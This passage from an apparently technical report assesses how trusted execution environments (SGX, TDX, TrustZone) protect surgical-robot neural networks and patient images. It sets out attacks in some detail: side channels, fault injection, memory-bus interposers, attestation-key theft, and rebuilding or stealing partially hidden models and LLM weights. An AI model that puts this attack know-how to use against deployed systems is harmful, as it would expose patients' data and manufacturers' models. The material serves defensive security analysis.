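File size was a poor guide to memory use. DenseNet121's file would fit into the 41 MB left for a model, but the model had to be split into more parts than ResNet101, whose file is over five times as large. This is because individual operations differ in how much working memory they need. For 97% of their run, the two largest models used at most about 470 MB and 530 MB, several times what the enclave could hold.

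When whole models were already in memory, SGX slowed the largest by a factor of 3.65 and the other three large models by factors of 2.15 to 2.38. Paging had little effect on the four small models. The processor completed about as many instructions per cycle for large models as for small ones, and Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis conclude that paging was the main bottleneck.

Loading and decrypting a model from disk for each request took much longer, increasing the time by a further 1.37 to 1.82 times for small models and 3.84 to about 6.2 times for large ones. Splitting the models recovered part of this time. DenseNet121 ran 1.46 times faster and EfficientNet V2 4.04 times faster than when the whole model was loaded from disk, but splitting made no real difference to the two smallest models.

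For EfficientNet V2, these ratios give times of about 4.6 seconds with the model in memory, up to 28 seconds when it is loaded from disk, and perhaps 7 seconds when it is split into parts. A surgical robot would run the same few networks throughout an operation and could keep them in memory, so the slowdown of about two to four times is more relevant. Splitting is more useful for a server that switches between many models.

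Even without SGX, none of the eight models could process each frame within the 33 ms that a 30-frame-per-second camera allows. SqueezeNet, the smallest, took a millisecond too long. These times include sending the request and returning the result, and a newer processor would be faster. Still, the lack of a GPU seems a bigger obstacle to live video than the enclave. An ultrasound system that analyses a still image while the doctor waits could tolerate a delay of a second or two, which may be why SGX suited Demetics.

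Splitting does not help when a single operation needs more memory than the enclave has, or when later parts depend on a lot of stored data from earlier ones. Server SGX would remove most of the paging, since even EfficientNet V2 would need only about a thousandth of 512 GB of enclave memory. But Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis did not test server SGX, and they question whether the speedup would justify its weaker physical protection.

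### Intel's withdrawal of SGX

The Core i7 in their test machine belongs to a product line that Intel no longer equips with SGX. In a post on its server plans, Intel said it had moved its client processors, used in laptops and desktop PCs, towards other security technologies while continuing SGX on Xeon. Intel's *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands* lists attestation support for selected Xeon E processors and for Xeon Scalable processors from the third generation on. A robot maker that wanted SGX in a new product would therefore have to use a Xeon.

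Intel is now phasing out that option too. In June 2026, Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) still advertised SGX as a feature of the new Xeon 6+. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that Diamond Rapids would be the last Xeon generation to include it. *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (Roach, 2026) gives 2027 as the launch date for Diamond Rapids. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, and *Конец эпохи SGX* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this includes security updates.

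This schedule is awkward for hospital equipment. If a manufacturer sold a robot with a Diamond Rapids processor in 2028 and the hospital used it for ten years, security updates would stop after perhaps three to five years, leaving the robot without them for at least half its working life. If Intel also closed its attestation services, the manufacturer might be unable to approve a repaired machine with a new processor. A robot that had already sealed its model key could probably still start, but any newly discovered flaw in SGX would remain unpatched.

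Intel's replacement is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine (a software-based computer with its own operating system). Antipov explains that companies can move existing software into TDX without rewriting much of it, whereas SGX requires developers to adapt their programs. Intel has published guidance for moving from SGX to TDX, but the conversion is not automatic.

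TDX would also ease the GPU problem. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, which extends protection to the link between the processor and a suitable accelerator. In principle, a robot could run an ordinary Linux AI system with a GPU inside the protected area. But the trusted computing base would be much larger because it would include the virtual machine's entire operating system. A flaw anywhere in that system could expose the network's weights.

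Two weaknesses of server SGX would remain under TDX. Intel states that TDX does not defend against physical replay of memory and does not aim to stop the host software from denying service to a protected virtual machine.

TDX is also mainly a server technology. Intel's *Security* page for its Autonomous Mobile Robot platform, which is not designed for surgery, lists secure boot, virtualisation, encrypted storage and Total Memory Encryption, and does not mention SGX or TDX. Total Memory Encryption encrypts everything sent to the memory chips, which makes it harder to read weights from the hardware. But the processor decrypts the data for whatever software is running, so malware that controls the operating system could still copy the weights.

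The closest thing to an enclave on that platform is the Dynamic Application Loader, which runs small Java programs on a separate security controller. A robot maker might use it to protect a model's decryption key, but the network would still have to run on the main processor.

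## Key extraction and memory-bus attacks on Intel SGX

On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from a Gemini Lake computer. This key protects the secrets behind SGX's attestation and sealing. Gemini Lake is a platform of low-power Intel processors, sold as Pentium Silver and Celeron, that was released before Intel withdrew SGX from such products.

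### What the wrapping key decrypts

Each SGX processor stores two root keys in fuses that cannot be changed after manufacture: a root provisioning key for attestation and a root sealing key for sealing. Someone with a powerful microscope might be able to read the fuses, so the chip stores both keys encrypted and decrypts them with a wrapping key that Intel builds into the circuits. Every chip has its own root keys, but Lauverjat explains in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that all chips made from the same mask (the template for printing the circuits) share one wrapping key.

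In August 2024 Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies extracted both root keys in their encrypted form. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Ermolov had spent about seven years breaking into protected parts of Intel processors and had already reached the internal debugging system of Gemini Lake chips. Intel (2024) replied that an attacker would still have to break the encryption. Lauverjat, whose employer had built an SGX product for AI inference, also considered the encrypted keys useless, but warned that attackers could forge attestation if they also obtained the wrapping key, the loss of which was announced 19 months later.

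An attacker with the wrapping key and a chip's encrypted root keys can decrypt the root keys and use them to sign false attestation reports. The attacker could forge a report that names the manufacturer's program and so obtain the model key for a different program running without protection. With both root keys, the attacker should also be able to open files sealed on that chip.

A rival could try this without access to a robot, using an old Gemini Lake laptop, if the manufacturer's server accepted any genuine SGX processor. The server could prevent this by accepting only the processor models used in the manufacturer's robots, so this particular key poses little risk to a maker of Xeon-based robots.

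Intel (2026) says the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and does not affect TDX. It says the researcher had physical access to test machines that lacked the latest fixes. The machines' makers had also failed to lock part of the firmware storage at the end of production, which left it open to changes. The researcher got into the processor's debugging state through flaws that Intel had already fixed, some dating back to 2017.

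This reply is only partly reassuring. Correct settings make it harder to extract a machine's own root keys, but a badly configured machine exposes the same wrapping key that protects well-configured ones. A robot maker that buys ready-made computer boards also depends on its supplier to have finished the factory settings. Lauverjat had expected Intel to revoke the affected processors if someone broke their attestation. Intel instead announced "informational changes" to its attestation service, which point to a security advisory. That wording suggests each manufacturer has to decide whether to keep trusting the chips.

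### Attacks by malware

Most earlier attacks on SGX needed only malware with operating-system privileges.

The simplest of these attacks uses page faults. Malware that controls the operating system can mark nearly all of an enclave's 4 KB pages as unavailable. Each time the enclave tries to use one of these pages, the processor interrupts it and reports the page to the operating system. The malware then makes that page available and marks the previous one as unavailable again. This gives the attacker an ordered list of the pages the enclave used, but not the data in them.

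Software that decompresses JPEG images takes shortcuts in smooth areas and does more work in detailed ones, so the order of its page accesses depends on the picture's content. In 2015, researchers used this order to recover the outlines of images from a research system designed for SGX. A robot that decompressed endoscope video inside an enclave could leak patients' images in the same way.

The malware can also track the enclave's memory accesses through caches, the small, fast memories inside a processor. It fills a shared cache with its own data, lets the enclave run and then times how long it takes to read that data back. Slow reads show where the enclave's data displaced the malware's. Caches store data in lines of 64 bytes, so this method locates an access 64 times more precisely than a page fault does. Intel has no general fix for either method and expects developers to write code whose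 memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

Foreshadow (2018) read enclave data directly by exploiting transient execution. To save time, a processor begins later instructions before it has finished checking earlier ones, and cancels the results if a check fails. The malware tried to read a secret byte from an enclave page that it had marked as absent. The processor rejected the read, but by then it had passed the byte from its fastest cache to the malware's next instruction, which used it to pick one of 256 entries in a table. If the byte was 42, entry 42 moved into the cache and stayed there after the cancellation. The malware then timed a read of each of the 256 entries, and the fastest read revealed the byte.

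By repeating this, the researchers read whole enclaves, including the Intel enclave that holds the attestation key. Intel released updates that clear the fastest cache when the processor leaves an enclave, renewed the attestation keys, and corrected the design in later chips. Wikipedia's *Software Guard Extensions* describes two similar attacks that followed. SGAxe, for which Intel first issued an advisory in January 2020, again took attestation keys from Intel's enclave. ÆPIC Leak, a 2022 flaw in the processor's interrupt controller, exposed encryption keys to an attacker with administrator rights.

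Plundervolt, made public in December 2019, caused errors inside the enclave. Intel processors allowed software to lower their voltage to save power. When malware lowered the voltage slightly too far, multiplications sometimes gave wrong results, although the enclave's memory protection kept working.

One wrong multiplication can reveal an RSA signing key. RSA software keeps two prime numbers secret and publishes their product. It usually calculates a signature in two halves, one for each prime. If the low voltage corrupts only one half, the difference between the correct and faulty signatures is a multiple of the other half's prime. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so the public product is 77. A correct signature of 30 and a faulty one of 51 differ by 21. The largest number that divides both 21 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes.

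Intel's fix let a computer's firmware turn off the voltage control, and attestation showed whether it was off. A later attack, VoltPillager, got around this with cheap hardware connected to the mainboard's voltage regulator, though the attacker had to open the case. A low voltage might also change the output of a protected neural network, since neural networks consist largely of multiplications. However, the published attacks mostly targeted cryptographic software.

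These fixes protect only machines that have them. PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player program, used SGX to hide the discs' decryption keys from the computer's owner, much as a robot maker would hide a neural network from a hospital. The program accepted computers that attestation had marked as out of date, because its maker could not force home users to update their firmware. Researchers copied the contents of its enclave and could extract the disc keys. A robot maker can install updates on service visits, but it would still have to decide whether to withhold a new neural network from a hospital that had missed an update.

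### What memory accesses reveal about a neural network

Attackers can also use these methods on neural networks. A recent attack, TDXRay, recovered users' prompts from language models running under TDX. *OTRO* (2026) explains that the attack exploited the tokenizer, which splits text into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table. All the virtual machine's memory was encrypted, but the location of each lookup revealed the piece of text. TDXRay found these locations by combining control of memory pages with cache observation. Across several model families, the recovered prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals.

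Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that software inside the TEE can prevent such leaks if developers follow Intel's guidance. For a tokenizer, that means making the pattern of lookups the same for every text, which *OTRO* tries to do with a technique called oblivious memory. SGX also leaves page management to the operating system, so a language model in an enclave would probably have the same weakness. A voice assistant in an operating theatre could then reveal what the surgeon said.

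The networks that interpret endoscope video have no tokenizer. Most use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights across the whole picture and normally read the same memory addresses whatever the picture shows. An observer could still learn the number and size of the layers from the order and length of the reads, which would help a rival build a copy but reveal little about the patient.

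The weights can leak through activation functions, which turn the total at each artificial neuron into its output. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes how an attacker can recover weights through the operating system's control of memory pages. Some activation functions use an exponential, which software often calculates with different code for different ranges of numbers. An attacker who can see which code ran knows roughly how large the neuron's total was. By varying the input, the attacker can find the point where the code switches, where the total equals a known number. Each such point gives one equation for the unknown weights, and enough equations determine them.

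Malware on a robot could vary the input, because camera frames reach the enclave through the ordinary operating system. Whether this would work depends on the network. Many vision networks use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative totals with zero. A processor can do this with a single instruction that runs the same way for every total. A manufacturer would have to check the compiled program, since a compiler can turn the same source code into either that instruction or code that runs differently depending on the total.

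### Attacks on the memory bus

An attacker who can open the machine can also use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the computer. Researchers published four such attacks between October 2025 and September 2026, all of which also require control of the server's system software. In the table, SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to Intel TDX, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

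| Attack | What the interposer does | Reported cost | Platforms affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Records encrypted data | About $1,000 | SGX on third-generation Xeon with DDR4 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Redirects memory addresses | Under $50 | SGX on third-generation Xeon and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
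| DDRop (2026) | Drops writes | $159 | TDX, server SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |

WireTap works because server SGX produces the same encrypted result when the processor writes the same data to the same address twice. If a block of memory can hold only a few possible values, an attacker can build a dictionary that matches each encrypted result to its value. WireTap did this while Intel's enclave signed an attestation report, and used the dictionary to recover a one-time secret number from the signature calculation.

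That number is enough to find the signing key. In this type of signature, *s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*, where *d* is the private signing key, *k* is the one-time number, *h* is a hash of the message, and *r* and *s* are the published signature. All the arithmetic is modulo a publicly known prime. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation to get *d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*. Cyber Security News' *New WireTap Attack Break Server SGX To Exfiltrate Sensitive Data* reports that the attack took the attestation key from a fully trusted server in under 45 minutes.

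A dictionary would work poorly for reading a neural network's weights, because the encryption works on 16-byte blocks and 16 one-byte weights have far too many possible combinations to list. But the attacker can use the stolen attestation key to forge a report, and the manufacturer's server will then send the attacker the model's decryption key.

Battering RAM uses an interposer that makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell (Keysight, 2025). The processor checks for such duplicates at startup, so the interposer creates them only afterwards. The attacker can then move encrypted data from one memory region to another. All enclaves on a server share one encryption key, so data moved from a victim's enclave can decrypt correctly in the attacker's. This allowed the researchers to read and change any enclave's memory. According to SecurityWeek, they confirmed that no software or firmware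 update can fix the problem.

Intel suggests that the optional integrity mode on some newer Xeons can help against Battering RAM. But the DDR4 servers that the attack broke do not have this mode, and the Xeons that do have it use DDR5, on which address redirection is already impractical.

TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5. SecurityWeek reports that its interposer has to be soldered to the memory module. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, used them to defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's protected GPUs. An attacker could then claim to run an AI model on a protected GPU while running it without protection. This weakens the case for using TDX to protect a robot's GPU.

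*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of freshness protection, which would let the processor detect out-of-date data in memory. Suppose memory holds the number 5 and the processor replaces it with 8. If the write of 8 never arrives, the processor later reads 5, which still decrypts correctly. Early SGX's integrity tree would have caught this, but server SGX and TDX lack one. The attack makes a memory module discard a write by causing an error in the command, then blocks the module's error signal. Its interposer runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. TEE.fail's equipment was bulkier and had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice. After one visit to install the interposer, the attacker can do everything else through software.

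DDRop takes over part of TDX's memory management by dropping writes to memory. When TDX's firmware sets up a new page table, which records where a virtual machine's memory is, it first clears the space. DDRop drops the writes that would clear it, which leaves in place data that the attacker prepared earlier. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

In TDX's default mode, this let the researchers corrupt the setting that forbids debugging of another virtual machine. The corruption turned the setting into random data, so each attempt had a 50% chance of enabling debugging. When it worked, they copied the victim's memory in readable form and restored the original data. In a second attack, they gave their own virtual machine the launch fingerprint of a trusted one, and the processor signed it as genuine. TDX's stronger integrity mode stops the debugging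 attack but not the forged fingerprint. The team lists server SGX among the affected designs, but its detailed demonstrations are on TDX.

DDRop might also make a protected robot program read an old camera frame or an old target for the instrument. But an attacker who already controls the operating system has easier ways to move an arm, such as changing the target after it leaves the TEE, so the greater danger is to the network's weights and the patient's images.

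### Whether physical attacks count

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and Arm told the Battering RAM team that physical attacks were outside their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail.

In 2025 the company Fortanix also told Intel about a possible attack in which an interposer replays old memory, the weakness that DDRop later exploited. Intel decided not to give WireTap and Battering RAM a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. A hospital that tracks flaws by CVE number might therefore miss them.

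De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the servers. They also mention people who tamper with equipment during delivery and authorities that demand access. Their argument is stronger for a robot than for a cloud server. A data centre has guards and locked racks, while a robot stands in a hospital for years, and a rival with a second-hand robot could spend as long as it liked attacking it. The cost would not deter an attacker, since the parts for DDRop cost about a thousandth as much as those for the ARTS research robot.

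Intel advises companies that rely on attestation to check how well the machines are physically protected. The owner of a group of servers can help by showing which platform certificates belong to it. A robot maker could adapt this by recording each robot's certificate at the factory and releasing model keys only to the robots on its list. An attacker could then no longer obtain the model with a key stolen from an unrelated server, though one stolen from a listed robot would still work.

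All four memory-bus attacks targeted servers, not medical devices. Servers have removable memory modules, which make it easy to insert an interposer. Many compact computers have memory chips soldered to the mainboard, so the same attack would take more skill and might damage the machine. A robot with a standard Xeon board and removable memory would be much closer to the tested servers.

### Attested connections that lead to the wrong machine

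Attestation can also fail without a stolen key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for secure websites. An attacker can divert a connection so that the client checks a genuine TEE but encrypts its data for a compromised machine. This works because the attestation shows which software is running but not which machine is at the other end. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

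In the robot example, the manufacturer's server is the client, and the data it sends is the model key. A diverted connection could deliver that key to someone else's computer even though the robot's attestation was genuine. A manufacturer can defend against this more easily than a cloud customer can, because it handles every robot before delivery. It could have each robot's TEE create its own key pair at the factory, record the public key, and use it to encrypt the model key. Another computer that received the encrypted model key could not decrypt it unless an attacker had already extracted the robot's private key.

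## Splitting a neural network across ARM TrustZone

Phones and many embedded boards use ARM processors, whose usual TEE is TrustZone. TrustZone typically gives protected code much less memory than server SGX does, so researchers tried running only part of a neural network in the secure world and the rest on the ordinary processor or a GPU. Later attacks broke many of these designs, some by starting from the same public networks that developers use to train their own.

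### How TrustZone divides a processor

*Towards Trustworthy TrustZone-Assisted TEEs* (Cerdeira, 2024) describes how TrustZone works in hardware. Each processor core has a security bit, which is 0 while the core runs secure-world code and 1 while it runs normal-world code. The core attaches this bit to every request it sends over the bus, the shared connection to memory and devices. A controller in front of the memory keeps a list of secure regions and rejects any request for them whose bit is 1. Another controller does the same for devices. Secure-world code can use both secure and normal memory.

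The caches store the bit with each line of data, so the processor doesn't have to empty them whenever it changes worlds. The two worlds still compete for the same cache space, which creates a side channel.

The controllers are separate from the processor cores, and not every chip has them. The Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 have TrustZone cores but no controllers, so they cannot isolate the secure world's memory. A robot maker could develop secure-world software on one of these boards and see it run correctly even though its memory is unprotected.

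A vision program on Linux cannot enter the secure world directly, so its request for a protected network to process a camera frame takes several steps.

1. The program puts the frame in memory that both worlds can read and calls a TrustZone driver in the Linux kernel.
2. The driver executes a special instruction, the secure monitor call, which ordinary programs cannot use.
3. This starts the secure monitor, a small program with the processor's highest privileges. It changes the security bit and hands control to the trusted operating system, which manages the secure world.
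4. The trusted operating system runs the protected program named in the request. If the program is not yet in memory, the system first loads it and checks that it is authentic.
5. The result returns to Linux by the same route.

The change of processor state in step 3 is called a world switch, and a second one takes place on the way back.

OP-TEE, an open-source trusted operating system that many researchers use, runs on whichever core made the request. It pauses some requests when Linux has an interrupt to handle, and runs others to completion with Linux's interrupts blocked. A long inference run the second way would delay everything else on that core, which could include a 1 ms control loop.

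The secure world's memory is usually small and fixed. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a typical range of 16 to 64 MB. Even with its weights reduced to 26 MB, ResNet-50 would fit only at the upper end of that range.

### One secure world for everything

With SGX, each program can have its own enclave, and an attacker who breaks into one gains no extra power over the rest of the machine. TrustZone puts all protected code in the same secure world, under a trusted operating system that can usually access all of the machine's memory. A robot's neural network might share that world with the code that stores keys and checks software updates.

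Cerdeira and collaborators studied 207 vulnerability reports on five trusted operating systems and identified excessive privileges as one of the most basic weaknesses. In their example, an attacker who has taken over a protected program searches memory for the main operating system's kernel and plants a backdoor in it. A bug in a neural-network library could therefore do more damage in the secure world than outside it. ARM processors from version 8.4 of the architecture can isolate several trusted operating systems from each other, but the software that does this can still access the whole machine.

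Basic TrustZone also lacks SGX's remote attestation and memory encryption. Without encryption, an attacker who probed the memory bus could read the weights directly, with none of the work needed to extract keys from SGX.

### DarkneTZ and the last layers

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) split neural networks between the normal and secure worlds of a HiKey 960, a development board comparable to a mobile phone. Later attacks undermined its main result, but it remains a clear example of partial protection.

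The team wanted to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker who has a record, such as a patient's scan, works out whether the developer trained the network on it. They assumed the attacker had complete control of the normal world.

One system put a neural network's last layers in TrustZone's secure world. These layers learn what separates the classes and reveal the most about individual training examples, while the first layers learn general features useful for many tasks, such as the colours in a picture. Linux ran the first layers and passed their output through shared memory to a protected program under OP-TEE. That program ran the remaining layers, which the board stored in encrypted form, and adjusted the confidence scores before returning them.

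The board had 4 GB of ordinary memory but only 16 MB of secure memory, of which the protected program could use 14 MB. Several layers of AlexNet and VGG-7, two small image-recognition networks, could fit. For six larger networks, with files of 4 to 159 MB, the team protected only the last layer. On another board with 5 MB of secure memory, an output layer for 1,000 classes alone took up 4 MB.

Protecting the last layer added about 3% to the processor time for inference on the small networks and less than 2% on the larger ones. Filling the secure world with as many layers as possible increased the time for a single inference by up to ten times. Much of the increase probably came from starting the protected program and reserving its memory, which a robot would need to do only once. The paper's summary gives an overhead of 10% for a full secure world, but that figure comes from training.

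Mo and colleagues measured privacy by having an attacker identify training examples in a set of test pictures and calculating the percentage of those identifications that were correct. Half of the test pictures were training examples, so guessing would score about 50%. Hiding the last layer reduced the attacker's score from 84.7% to 51.1% for AlexNet, trained on the CIFAR-100 collection of small photographs, and from 88.3% to 50.6% for a 110-layer ResNet. Hiding the first layers instead made no significant difference.

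### Masking the data

Another approach disguises the data, then gives most of the calculation to a fast but untrusted processor. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) did this with an SGX enclave and a GPU, though the method would work with any TEE.

Most of a network's computation is linear steps, which multiply an input *x* by a table of weights *W*. The TEE generates a random mask *r* and calculates *Wr* in advance. When the input arrives, the TEE sends *x* + *r* to the GPU. The GPU returns *W*(*x* + *r*), which equals *Wx* + *Wr*, and the TEE subtracts *Wr* to get *Wx*.

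The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so *x* + *r* is equally likely to be any value and reveals nothing about *x*. Suppose the prime is 97, the weight is 3, the input is 5 and the mask is 90. The GPU receives 95, computes 3 × 95 = 285 and returns 91, the remainder after division by 97. The TEE has already computed 3 × 90 = 270, which leaves a remainder of 76. It subtracts 76 from 91 and gets 15, which is 3 × 5.

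Masking does not work for activation functions because they are not linear. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input is −5 and the mask is 8, the GPU would apply ReLU to 3 and return 3. Subtracting ReLU(8) = 8 gives −5, but the correct answer is 0. The TEE therefore has to calculate activation functions itself. In VGG16, a common image-recognition network, non-linear steps took only about 1.5% of the computing time.

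The TEE must use each mask only once. If it added the same mask to two inputs, an attacker could subtract one masked input from the other and obtain the exact difference between the original inputs. With two successive video frames, that difference would show the outline of whatever had moved.

The GPU might also return a wrong answer, which matters more on a robot than in most applications. To detect this, the TEE chooses a secret list of random numbers *s* and calculates *Ws* in advance. It then checks that the GPU's answer multiplied by *s* equals the input multiplied by *Ws*. This takes far less work than repeating the layer. With the settings that Tramèr and Boneh chose, an attacker had less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of getting a wrong result past the checks on a 50-layer network. The TEE can reuse *s* because it never sends *s* to the GPU.

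With masking and checking, Slalom ran 4 to 11 times faster than the same networks entirely inside SGX. This speed depends on having masks ready, and calculating *Wr* takes as much work as calculating *Wx*. Slalom describes this as practical when inputs arrive at irregular intervals, leaving time to prepare, but surgical video arrives continuously. VGG16's convolutions produce about 13.5 million values per frame, so the stored corrections would take up about 41 MB per frame at three bytes per value. An hour of video at 30 frames per second would need more than 4 TB.

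Slalom also gives the GPU the real weights. It could hide a patient's images from malware, but it would not stop anyone from copying the manufacturer's network. Later designs tried to protect the weights by giving the GPU a scrambled version.

### Rebuilding a protected network from a public one

Developers often fine-tune a public network, which means training it further on their own data. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2023) showed that an attacker can use the same public network to fill in the parts that a TEE hides.

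The attacker first works out which public network has the same structure as the protected one, then copies the exposed weights into it, keeping the public weights wherever the real ones are hidden. Finally, the attacker runs a few pictures through the protected network and trains the copy on its outputs. The number of pictures was less than 1% of the number in the original training set.

The team tested five kinds of partial protection. The table's middle column gives the share of test pictures that the stolen copy classified correctly when the target was ResNet18, a small ResNet, trained on CIFAR-100. The last column compares the copies' accuracy with that of copies made when the TEE hid the whole network, averaged over 12 combinations of network and data.

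| What the TEE hides | Accuracy of the copy | Average compared with hiding everything |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 times |
| Last layer, as in DarkneTZ | 70.1% | 3.92 times |
| First four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 times |
| Largest 1% of weights, and activation functions | 74.8% | 3.91 times |
| A random 20% of layers | 79.3% | 3.76 times |
| Activation functions, with scrambled weights outside | 78.5% | 4.28 times |
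| Whole network | 15.4% | 1 |

Scrambling the weights gave no protection on average, because the attacker could recover 95% of them by comparing them with the public network.

Membership inference also worked again. Against ResNet18 with its last layer hidden, the attacker correctly determined whether a picture was a training example 81.1% of the time, compared with 82.8% when nothing was hidden. The attacker no longer needed the protected network's confidence scores because the copy supplied its own. Mo and colleagues had not considered an attacker who starts from a public network. The two studies trained their networks differently and used different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

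Hiding more layers helps, but it soon removes the advantage of splitting the network. A developer who protected the last layers had to put an average of 82% of the calculation in the TEE to make theft as hard as it is with the whole network hidden. In eight of the 12 cases, the TEE had to do all of the calculation. Stopping membership inference required only 16.5% on average. The amount varied so irregularly between networks and datasets that a manufacturer would have to test every new model.

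Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to fine-tuning the network before deciding which parts to hide. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, which spreads private information through all of it. Their alternative, TEESlice, leaves the public network unchanged and trains small additional pieces called slices on the private data. The training process removes slices one group at a time as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original. The TEE runs the slices and the activation functions, while the GPU runs the public layers on masked data, as in Slalom.

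The copy of ResNet18 reached only 10.9% accuracy against TEESlice. The TEE did about 5% of the calculation on average. Most networks lost little accuracy, but ResNet18 fell from 79.9% to 76.8% on CIFAR-100, a drop that might be too large for surgical use.

On a desktop PC with SGX and a GPU, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 pictures per second, compared with 2 to 8 entirely inside SGX and 103 to 495 on the GPU without protection. Every TEESlice result exceeded the 30 per second needed for live video, but these speeds exclude the time spent preparing masks. ResNet18, the public network used in these tests, ran at 7.67 pictures per second inside SGX. At that rate, the enclave would need almost four hours to prepare masks for one hour of video, unless the manufacturer calculated them elsewhere and sent them to the robot.

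### Reused noise in language models

Fresh masks add more overhead for large language models. Saini and colleagues calculated that one table of weights in each layer of the public model LLaMA-3 8B takes up 224 MB in the form that masking requires. Computing the effect of a fresh mask inside the TEE took over 70 ms per layer, or more than two seconds per token.

Designers can avoid this by preparing a few random masks, perhaps ten, and storing their effects. For each input, the TEE mixes the masks in new random proportions and mixes their stored effects in the same proportions. This cut the time per layer to 0.23 ms and the memory to about 0.7 MB.

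Such mixtures follow a pattern, even though they look random. For example, if the TEE stores only one mask, (1, 2), and multiplies it by a random number each time, the second part of the noise is always twice the first. If the input is (7, 4) and the random number is 3, the noise is (3, 6) and the attacker sees (10, 10). Subtracting twice the first number from the second gives −10, the same result as for the original input. Ten stored masks produce a more complicated pattern, but an attacker can find it after observing slightly more than ten outputs.

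Saini and colleagues applied this to a design based on TransLinkGuard, which gives the GPU the real weights in a shuffled order and keeps the order secret in the TEE. The attacker controls everything outside the TEE and can choose its inputs. Sending only zeros makes the TEE return pure noise, which reveals the noise pattern. The attacker then sends inputs containing a single 1, filters out the noise and sees where the 1 has moved. Repeating this for every position reveals the shuffle, so the attacker can put the weights back in order.

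The attack recovered one layer's secrets from LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The test used simulated protection rather than a commercial product, but the weakness is in the mathematics and does not depend on a flaw in the TEE. Fresh masks would prevent the attack, but in one test they increased the wait for the first piece of text from 3.6 to 187 seconds. Slalom uses each mask only once, so it is not vulnerable.

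The same shortcut weakens some checks on the GPU's work. Two systems, Soter and TSQP, hide test inputs with known answers among the real inputs, and make each test by combining items from a small stored set. An attacker who learns the pattern can answer the tests correctly and falsify the other results. On a robot, malware could then change which tissue the network labelled as an artery while the TEE still reported that the GPU was working properly.

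### Surgical networks with a public origin

A surgical vision network that a company fine-tuned from a public one would be a good target for the attack by Zhang and colleagues, although no one seems to have published a test on such a network. Their tests used everyday photographs and faces. Endoscope video looks very different from the images used to train most public networks, so fine-tuning would probably change the weights more than in those tests. That would make the public version of a hidden layer a poorer substitute, but the exposed layers would also contain more of the company's work. A manufacturer that wanted to prevent copying would be unwise to rely on hiding the last layer.

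Hiding the whole network would not rule out copying either, because an attacker can still train a copy on its outputs. Zhang and colleagues say that this usually takes tens of thousands of queries and produces a less accurate copy. A robot processing 30 frames per second would run 50,000 queries in under half an hour, though successive frames are so similar that many would add little to the copy's training. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the network returns one label per image. A segmentation network returns a label for every pixel, about two million for a full high-definition frame, which probably makes each output much more useful to an attacker.

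Membership inference seems a smaller danger here, since the attacker must already have the patient's video to test it. It could still reveal the patient's diagnosis if the training set contained only patients with a particular disease.

The remaining defences may also look stronger in the literature than they are. Only about a quarter of the attack papers Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed covered theft of models or similar intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers.

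TEESlice is the most promising of these designs for a surgical network, but its speed was measured on SGX, and TrustZone's small memory would be a problem. The secure world would have to apply the activation functions to each layer's output. For a full high-definition picture, ResNet-50's largest output is 33 MB, more than twice the memory available to a protected program on the HiKey board. The robot would have to shrink the picture or pass the output through the secure world in pieces, possibly switching worlds twice for each piece.

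## Running whole models on an embedded board with an accelerator

The alternative to protecting part of a network is to protect all of it, along with the accelerator that runs it. On many embedded boards the accelerator is a neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit designed for a network's calculations. Wang, Shi and colleagues found in *TZ-LLM* (2026) that the NPU on a Rockchip RK3588 chip processes a prompt 12.5 times faster than the chip's processor cores when running the language model Llama-3-8B.

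The obstacle is the driver, the software that operates the accelerator. Drivers are usually large, written for Linux and partly closed-source. Wang and colleagues estimate that Rockchip's NPU driver and the parts of Linux it needs total more than 60,000 lines of code. Moving this code into the TEE would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base. But if the driver stays in the normal world and handles unencrypted weights there, malware that controls Linux can copy the weights.

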